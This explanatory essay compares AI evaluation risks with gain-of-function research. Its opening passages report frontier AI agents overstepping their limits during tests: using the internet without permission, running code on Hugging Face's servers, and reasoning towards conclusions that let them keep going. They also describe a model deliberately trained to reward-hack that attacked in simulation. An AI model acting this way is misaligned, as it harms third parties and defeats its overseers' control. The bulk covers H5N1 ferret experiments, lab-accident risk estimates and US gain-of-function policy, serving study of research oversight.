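Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think everything they found was part of the exercise. Its researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the model behaved recklessly and its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The company still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

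The damage to Hugging Face and the other organisations therefore counts mainly against the tests, and its r_h is low because nobody else was about to cause it. But some of the models' willingness to overstep existed before the tests, and without the tests the companies might have learned about it later, from customers.

### Christiano's reply after the incidents

These incidents don't contradict Christiano's claim about weak models, since none of the models involved was weak. But the claim covers less of the field than it did in 2023, because researchers now build examples of failure in strong models too. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 training environments with flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

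That experiment gave Anthropic evidence that cheating during training can make a model more willing to do harm, so developers know what to fix. It also produced a capable model with a worse character than the original, so it resembles gain-of-function research more closely than anything in the 2023 exchange. The experiment was safe because another AI model simulated the results of every action and because Anthropic could keep the altered model to itself.

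The incidents also show how quickly an assessment of risks and benefits can go out of date. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. A virologist can reuse a safety assessment for the same virus, but an AI tester who keeps the same set-up may be putting a much more capable model into it every few months.

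Christiano's suspicion that researchers underestimate their own risks looks well founded. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious it was. Anthropic presented its models more favourably in its first account of its incidents than in its second.

Outside oversight has been uneven. OpenAI brought in the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had started two months earlier. Anthropic has agreed that, for an initial eight weeks, METR can question the company's staff and see transcripts from outside the dates of its incidents. Outside organisations can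 have accidents too. An outside company built the environments in which Anthropic's incidents happened, and AISI is itself one of the bodies that check on developers.

So far, these accidents have been easier to stop than the escape of a virus, which can keep spreading after the laboratory closes. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and AISI contained its incident by shutting down the runs. But someone has to notice an accident before they can stop it, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

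Testers could avoid most of this risk by keeping agents off the internet and simulating every system they interact with, but the results would be harder to interpret. When Anthropic ran its newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that was true, Anthropic is cautious about predicting what the models would do on the real internet.

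## The 2011 experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets

Flu researchers also have to study a danger indirectly. They can't infect people with a deadly virus to see whether it spreads, so they use ferrets, which develop many of the same flu symptoms as people.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported on ferret experiments with H5N1, a strain of bird flu. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. The two teams independently looked for genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, health authorities could then have watched for those changes in wild viruses.

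Both teams made viruses that passed between ferrets through the air. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The mutations in his virus already existed in nature, though not all in the same strain, so *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that H5N1 may already have been on its way to spreading between mammals. Kawaoka's team reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment with less virulent strains.

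It is still unclear how dangerous Fouchier's virus would have been to people. He first described it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Later he stressed that it spread less easily than seasonal flu, and that none of the six ferrets that caught it through the air had died. Two leading critics of the experiments, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby, pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that a result from so few animals was compatible with a true death rate of up to 46%.

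Ferret experiments are also an imperfect guide to how flu spreads between people. Buhnerkempe and colleagues found in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* that spread between ferrets broadly tracks spread between people, but that most experiments use too few ferrets to classify a new strain with confidence.

### Whether to print the details

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, reviewed them before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, according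 to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), but CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called it unprecedented.

The government said it would find a way to give the full details to researchers who needed them, but no system for doing so existed. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the editors of both journals reserved judgement until they knew how the system would work. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that the research could undermine a 2011 agreement on preparing for flu pandemics, under which countries share virus samples.

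In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, but they did not announce its end until January 2013.

Meanwhile, both teams had presented more data at a WHO meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. The board met again in March and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

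The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings might help with surveillance, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was common. The six dissenters concluded that someone could misuse the Fouchier manuscript in the near term. In their view, the modified viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain.

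The board's reversal is weak evidence about the value of secrecy, because its members had also received a different account of the virus. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told *Science* that the first manuscript had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

By the time the board tried to restrict the details, the researchers had made the viruses, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and both journals had the manuscripts. The board concluded that officials should identify such problems early in a project. The US government later tried to do this through new rules and a pause on funding that began in 2014.

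### Watching wild viruses

The main practical benefit that defenders of the experiments claimed was better surveillance. If researchers knew which mutations helped H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for them in samples from birds and sick people, and act before a pandemic started.

The best evidence for this comes from scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who reported in 2014 that they had sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 viruses there carried mutations identified in ferret experiments. They also used such mutations to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu that infects people. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that this happened but say there is no evidence that it led to better decisions. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so nobody could check whether the viruses that caused alarm were more dangerous than average.

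A mutation's effect also depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The changes that mattered in the ferret experiments did not have the same effect in some other H5N1 strains. The 2009 pandemic swine flu virus lacked a mutation that CDC scientists treated as an important warning sign, and Fouchier's laboratory had found that the mutation made no detectable difference in that virus. Someone relying on the list could have dismissed the virus that caused the pandemic.

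Surveillance was also slow. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) reports more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu between 2008 and 2013, involving over 5 million birds. Over the same period, one of the main databases received only about 1,400 genetic sequences from H5N1 in birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. Strong warnings did not always lead to action. Most live bird markets in China stayed open even though H7N9 had already infected people and natural samples of the virus spread between ferrets through the air.

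In March 2024 US officials confirmed that H5N1 was infecting dairy cattle, and genetic evidence later suggested that it had been spreading among them for months. Researchers could check the cattle viruses for mutations on lists that the ferret experiments had helped build. This helped them judge how well the virus had adapted to mammals, but it could not make up for the late detection. A virus from an infected farm worker in Texas carried a mutation linked to such adaptation, but *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) had noted that virologists knew about that mutation before the ferret experiments. The experiments seem to have helped scientists interpret the outbreak, but it is harder to identify a decision that depended on them.

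### Vaccines, and proof of the threat

Defenders also argued that the experiments could help authorities decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. The NSABB majority listed this as a possible benefit in 2012, and a group of influenza scientists made the argument in more detail in 2014.

Lipsitch and Galvani reply that vaccine developers have often succeeded without a detailed understanding of how a virus spreads. A vaccine matched to a laboratory strain might also fail against the one that emerges, because an experiment tests only a few of the ways a virus could become transmissible. They would rather put the money into universal flu vaccines, which aim to protect against many strains. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the ferret experiments, so the experiments were not needed to start that work.

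The clearest scientific result was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which the NSABB said had been uncertain. Some defenders of the experiments considered this the most valuable finding, since nobody could prove that such a virus was possible without making one.

But the proof applied only to ferrets. Peter Palese, a prominent virologist who had doubted that H5N1 was a major threat, still considered it an open question afterwards whether the virus could spread between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect of the experiments on governments' preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. They thought responsible governments should have been preparing for one anyway.

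Even if the proof was worth having, only one team needed to find it. Two teams did so at about the same time, so the world would still have learned the main result if either had stayed out. The shares of the knowledge and of the misuse risk that others would have supplied (r_b and r_h) were therefore high. But each laboratory that handles such a virus adds its own risk of an accident, and so does each later experiment. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* in 2013 about their interest in similar work on H7N9.

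### How many deaths should we expect?

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to replace general assurances about laboratory safety with numbers. They offered an illustrative calculation with three inputs:

**expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does**

Lipsitch and Inglesby made two estimates of the chance of infection from accident records. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories working with tightly regulated pathogens and toxins reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels. They did 2,044 laboratory-years of work in that time, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The alternative estimate used records from a US government institute whose level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year.

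For the chance of spread, they cited *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), a simulation study that estimated it at roughly 10% to 20%. Estimates from simpler models ranged from 5% to 60%. To estimate deaths, they noted that past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when they wrote. They assumed that a new strain would kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected.

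| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in that pandemic | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

The death figures are the corrected ones from *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The original article gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic. The expected number of deaths is an average over all possible outcomes. In nearly every laboratory-year nobody would die, but the rare exception would kill so many people that it accounts for most of the average.

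Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that these figures might be too high, because flu laboratories often take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at other safety levels, and laboratories in some other countries have weaker standards than American ones.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

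Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same US accident reports but reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that his laboratory, which ten people could enter, would cause an infection that spread to someone else far less often than once every 33 billion years.

Fouchier reached this figure by starting with a rough estimate of the risk and lowering it in several steps. None of the reported US infections involved a virus, so he put the starting risk below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. His staff worked in pairs and handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, and he assumed these and other precautions cut the risk at least tenfold. He lowered the estimate further to account for vaccines, antiviral drugs, quarantine and the virus's adaptation to ferrets.

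Here is how those steps compare with Lipsitch and Inglesby's alternative estimate, a 1% risk of infection per worker-year:

| Fouchier's assumption | How much it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 infection per 70,000 worker-years, instead of 1 per 100 | About 700 times |
| Special precautions in Rotterdam | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
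| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine for exposed staff | 100 times |
| The virus spreads less easily in people than a pandemic strain | 2 times |

Multiplied together, these differences make Fouchier's figure about 2 billion times lower than theirs. Both sides use the same 5% to 60% chance of spread, so the gap comes entirely from the inputs in the table. The starting infection rate differs most, but the two factors of 100 have a larger combined effect.

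Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged nearly every row. They argued that finding no viral infections in a limited record doesn't show that the risk is below one divided by the number of years observed. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of seeing no infections in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a better upper limit. For 2,044 laboratory-years it is about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% they had started with. The limit should be higher still, because many of those laboratory-years involved bacteria or other safety levels.

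They also objected that many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting some of that protection twice. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and antiviral drugs would make an infected worker about 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure in time, and they thought Fouchier had no data to support a hundredfold reduction.

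Fouchier conceded that nobody had measured how well individual safety measures worked. He called his assumptions conservative and expected a fuller assessment to replace them. It seems reasonable to give his laboratory some credit for its precautions, as Lipsitch and Inglesby also accepted. But multiplying seven favourable assumptions produces an extreme answer even if each sounds only moderately optimistic.

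An estimate that low also has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model is wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.05% per worker-year, is right. For ten workers, this possibility alone adds a risk of about 1 in 200,000 a year, which is about 165,000 times Fouchier's figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby made this point in general terms, citing an earlier paper on very unlikely catastrophes.

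The two sides also disagreed about how many people a pandemic would kill. Fouchier thought the 60% death rate for H5N1 was much too high, since people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that there was little evidence that many cases had been missed. Their low estimate assumed a death rate of only 1%, so this dispute mostly affects the top of their range.

Fouchier's view that the virus might spread poorly in people also weakened the case for his experiments. If ferret results don't apply to people, the virus is less dangerous, but finding its mutations in wild strains gives health authorities a less reliable warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses are dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings would be false. They thought this might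 make the warnings useless or worse, but a warning that is right a quarter of the time would still be valuable if only one wild strain in thousands posed a serious threat. Nobody knew how often the warnings were right, which was a more basic problem.

A later assessment fell between the two extremes. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, working for the NIH, estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four, assuming that three-quarters of such research took place in other countries. This gave a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

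These figures are hard to compare with the others because they cover whole countries instead of one laboratory. They also rest on weak data, as Ritterson and Casagrande, both from Gryphon, acknowledged when they called for more basic research on laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, which is a risk of roughly 3.3% a year. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory-year would add a risk equal to between 0.3% and 3% of that. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, the work would have to reduce a year's expected deaths from natural pandemics by the same percentage to break even, though a lasting discovery could spread that benefit over many years. So Fouchier has to show that the experiments reduce the natural danger by enough, even if it is the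 greater one. He describes his laboratory in detail but offers much less evidence for that reduction.

### Real laboratory escapes

Both sides also cited history. Fouchier said that more than a century of research on human and animal flu had produced no recorded release, even when laboratories had little containment. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories made 639 reports of possible releases of regulated pathogens and toxins. Eleven involved infections, but none of the infected people died or infected anyone else.

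Lipsitch and Galvani cited the H1N1 flu that appeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009, which many scientists think came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977. Researchers at the time worked with much weaker containment and tested flu strains on people, so the outbreak is poor evidence about a modern high-security laboratory. He is right about that, but if the outbreak did begin with research, it shows that a released flu virus can spread around the world and circulate for decades.

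Other viruses have escaped from more secure laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby list infections in or from high-containment facilities in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004 and infected nine people, one of whom died. Health officials stopped that outbreak, but a flu outbreak might have been harder to stop because people can pass on flu before they feel ill.

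Fouchier's estimate covered only his own facility and trained staff, so it left out accidents like three that happened at the CDC in 2014. In each of them, staff moved material out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was safe. The material contained anthrax bacteria in one case and H5N1 in another, and in the third it may have contained live Ebola virus. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff in the first laboratory can't protect people in the next one if nobody there knows what they have received.

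The record of laboratory infections is also incomplete, because many go unreported and investigators often can't find the cause of those they know about. A 2008 review that both sides cite singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for poor reporting. The argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory has since revived the dispute without settling it. In 2023 *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* described the original controversy as never resolved.

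### Could safer experiments have answered the question?

Lipsitch and Galvani began their case for safer methods by considering a modest research programme of ten laboratories working for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2% yearly risk of an infection, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If one infection in ten spreads widely, the programme has about a 2% chance of starting a large outbreak.

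Lipsitch and Galvani compared this with the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical experiments on people. Under the Code, an experiment should produce benefits "unprocurable by other methods", and its risk should never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The Code was written with participants in mind, but they thought its principles applied even more strongly to research that could endanger everyone else.

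They argued that researchers could learn much of what they wanted without making a new virus that spreads between mammals. Researchers can use computer models to study how viral proteins work, and run laboratory tests on single proteins or viruses that can't reproduce. They can also compare natural viruses from birds and people, or study how seasonal flu, to which many people already have some immunity, became able to spread between humans. These methods are often cheaper and faster, so researchers can examine many more variants. Since the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus, they may learn more from testing many combinations than from studying one or two dangerous strains in detail.

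These were already ordinary ways of studying flu. When the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014, the NIH had more than 250 active projects with influenza, coronavirus, SARS or MERS in the title. The pause affected 18 of them.

The best reply is that a virus may need several properties at once to spread through the air, and tests on separate parts can't prove that a complete virus has them all. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding transmission will eventually require experiments with intact viruses, though they would start with strains to which people already have immunity. That would be safer, but it would not have shown whether H5N1 itself could become able to spread through the air.

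Whether an alternative is good enough therefore depends on what it has to replace. Under US guidance at the time, the test was whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. There may have been no full substitute for experiments testing whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Lipsitch and Galvani instead asked whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health. By that standard, a universal vaccine could count as an alternative even though it would not help explain how H5N1 evolves. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, similarly objects that later US guidance overlooks how different experiments can serve the same values.

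The broader standard suits research justified mainly by its health benefits, but it can be unfair to basic science, because a vaccine programme will usually look more useful than an experiment whose applications nobody can foresee. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that safer experiments can also lead to unexpected discoveries, so hoping for such a discovery is no reason to choose a more dangerous experiment.

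## United States rules on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

Since the ferret experiments, the US government has repeatedly rewritten its rules to identify such projects before they are finished. The rules work mainly through federal funding, so a university that breaks them can lose its grants, but they mostly don't cover companies that pay for their own research.

### From a list of agents to a ban

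The US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012, while its advisers were still reconsidering the two flu papers. Funding agencies had to identify any projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. A second policy, in September 2014, required universities and other institutions to help review projects.

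The list of 15 agents and toxins included H5N1 but not the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so the policy did not cover research on them. In October 2014, after accidents at the CDC that year, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The pause was meant to allow time for an assessment of risks and benefits, which Gryphon Scientific carried out. NIH let some of the affected projects resume before the pause ended.

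NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for grants that proposed making such viruses more dangerous (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The new review covered work expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Few projects went through it. In 2023 the government's advisers called the definition too narrow, since a virus can cause a pandemic without being both highly transmissible and highly virulent, as COVID-19 had just shown.

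The 2024 policy merged the two systems. NIH described Category 1 as dual-use research of concern, now with a much longer list of agents, and Category 2 as research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. NIH published its plan for applying the policy in January 2025, and West and Bohn (2025) explained it to university administrators that spring in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), institutions had drawn up their own plans for the 6 May start date.

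Federal agencies never used the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the policy. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its plan for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such projects run by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for all other dangerous gain-of-function projects until a new policy was in place.

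In July 2025 ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025). The organisations were alarmed that the agency had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research they considered essential to public health.

Earlier changes had mostly fixed gaps in coverage. With this one, the administration also wanted to stop some research outright instead of reviewing it. COVID-19 was a major reason. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, favours the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received NIH money. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* quotes him as wanting tighter control of foreign grants "so that a Wuhan situation never happens again". It also notes that US intelligence analysts thought a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence.

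### Seven outcomes and two conditions

The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and became public on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions:

**prohibited = (seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome) AND (could have significant negative societal consequences)**

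The seven outcomes, slightly shortened, are:

1. making the harm a biological agent causes worse;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
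7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first condition covers three cases. An experiment designed to produce one of these outcomes "seeks" it, even if the experiment fails. One that produces a more transmissible virus by accident "achieves" it. "Substantial risk" covers a project whose researchers don't want the outcome and haven't produced it, but could well do so.

The first condition alone would cover much of ordinary biology. Students routinely make harmless strains of *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic to tell which bacteria have taken up a new gene. That achieves the third outcome, but it shouldn't meet the second condition, which requires a possible event with substantially negative effects on something like public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.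 The consequences can also include an information hazard, so a dangerous method may count even if no organism leaves the laboratory.

None of the seven outcomes is new. The 2012 policy used nearly the same list, and *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson) traces most of it to a 2004 report known as the Fink Report. Research that met the earlier policy's criteria had to be reviewed and have a plan for managing the risk, whereas research that meets the new criteria cannot receive federal money. The new policy also drops the list of agents, so it covers viruses that were never listed, including any not yet discovered. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from regulating certain pathogens to regulating the possible consequences of research.

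Wain-Hobson points out that the ferret experiments would be prohibited. Both teams set out to make H5N1 more transmissible, and a pandemic is a significant consequence. Recreating the 1918 flu virus, as scientists did in 2005, would also be prohibited. A footnote to the first outcome adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms.

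### What "potential" means

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could result in a listed outcome and have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an outside review to confirm that it doesn't fall under the ban.

It is hard to tell which of the two categories some projects belong to. The policy says research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk". Suppose a team wants to test a new antiviral drug against a dangerous flu strain, and experts see a 5% chance that a resistant virus will emerge during the tests. That chance is probably non-trivial, so the project needs a review. It is unclear whether the risk is also substantial, which would mean the project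 is banned. If the team deliberately breeds resistant virus to learn how the drug might fail, it is seeking the third outcome, and the percentage no longer matters.

Drug developers have good reasons to run that last experiment, but it is unclear how the policy treats such work. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism. The only guidance on how this fits with the definition is a footnote, which calls for weighing the possible contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm. It doesn't specify how much benefit is enough, or whether a large benefit can exempt a project that otherwise meets both conditions. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, describes the banned work as posing the highest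 risks "without commensurate benefits", a condition that doesn't appear in the definition itself.

The policy does not prohibit designing a new pathogen only on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make the organism. The White House will also convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

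### Who decides, and what happens after a mistake

The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A proposal that the agency is seriously considering then needs a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must show how the team will change its experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. A plan to do such research safely is not enough, so a laboratory like Fouchier's could not qualify by citing its airtight cabinets.

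The assessment goes to a single review body for the whole government, with experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review for an emergency or for national security. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work was not covered, which is a useful check on people judging their own projects. The agencies that fund the research will set up the body and officials will sit on it, so the policy overstates its independence by calling it "independent third-party", though members must have no conflicts of interest.

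If at any point federally funded work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop the work immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise and report an unexpected result, both the researcher and the institution can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

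Such penalties give people a reason to take the rules seriously, but may also make them examine their results less closely. Reporting a clear result within a day stops the project, but when a result is ambiguous, the researcher must choose between halting work that may be harmless and risking five years without grants. The effect depends largely on whether agencies treat prompt reports leniently.

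Institutions that take federal life-science money must also check research paid for by others and report each year any that falls into either category. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal money to set up similar reviews, and it acknowledges that a ban covering everyone would need legislation.

### The argument over breadth

ASM (2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between banned and "potential" research ambiguous. It points out that some work that fully complied with earlier guidance now counts as dangerous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).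 Many scientists also fear that the wording will discourage studies the government never meant to stop, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

Some supporters of tighter rules also worry that the vague wording could make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). As a remedy, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous, so that different reviewers can apply the same standard.

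In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. ASPR says it replaces several complex and subjective policies with one standard. In a joint statement with other agencies, the Department of Health and Human Services promised continued support for vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. It also encouraged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research. Calling the old rules subjective is odd, because two people reading a list of agents, however crude, will usually agree on whether a virus is on it, while a test of "significant negative societal consequences" needs far more judgement.

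Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this kind of experiment, makes a better argument for the broad wording. He says no list can cover everything biologists will come up with, so the grey areas need case-by-case review. He also answers the charge that the policy will leave the country unprepared. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential to detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause a pandemic. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, and he asked for a single example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

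One candidate is the SARS coronavirus that researchers adapted to make mice ill, which let them test vaccines and drugs in mice. Changing a virus to suit a new host is the fifth outcome on the list. But a virus better adapted to mice may be no more dangerous to people, and Wain-Hobson could fairly say that he did not mean this kind of virus. His challenge also leaves out surveillance, the main benefit that defenders claimed for the ferret experiments.

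Most people on both sides would probably allow the mouse virus project and stop an attempt to make H5N1 spread between mammals. Under the definition, the mouse virus project can go ahead only if reviewers read the second condition sensibly, and a scientist planning a grant application can't yet know how they will read it.

### Where implementation stands

The policy sets several deadlines, counted from 20 July 2026:

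| Deadline | Days allowed | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | 90 | The government-wide review body |
| 17 November 2026 | 120 | Agencies' guidance to research institutions; the list of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | 180 | Each agency's own implementation guidance; institutions' review committees |

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance and doesn't mention the 180-day limit. The notice is consistent with the policy if NIH meant the instructions for institutions, which are due first, but the policy doesn't explain how those instructions differ from the guidance due in January.

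NIH's suspension of flagged projects ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all flagged projects as paused. By late November, after the first two deadlines, there was no public sign that the government had issued the guidance or set up the review body, or that any paused project had resumed. It is unclear whether that changed in December.

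Even if the agencies met the November deadline, the projects would have to go through the new review process before restarting, which can take 90 days. A project submitted on 17 November could wait until mid-February 2027 for a recommendation, about 20 months after NIH's June 2025 notice.

### The same definition applied to AI

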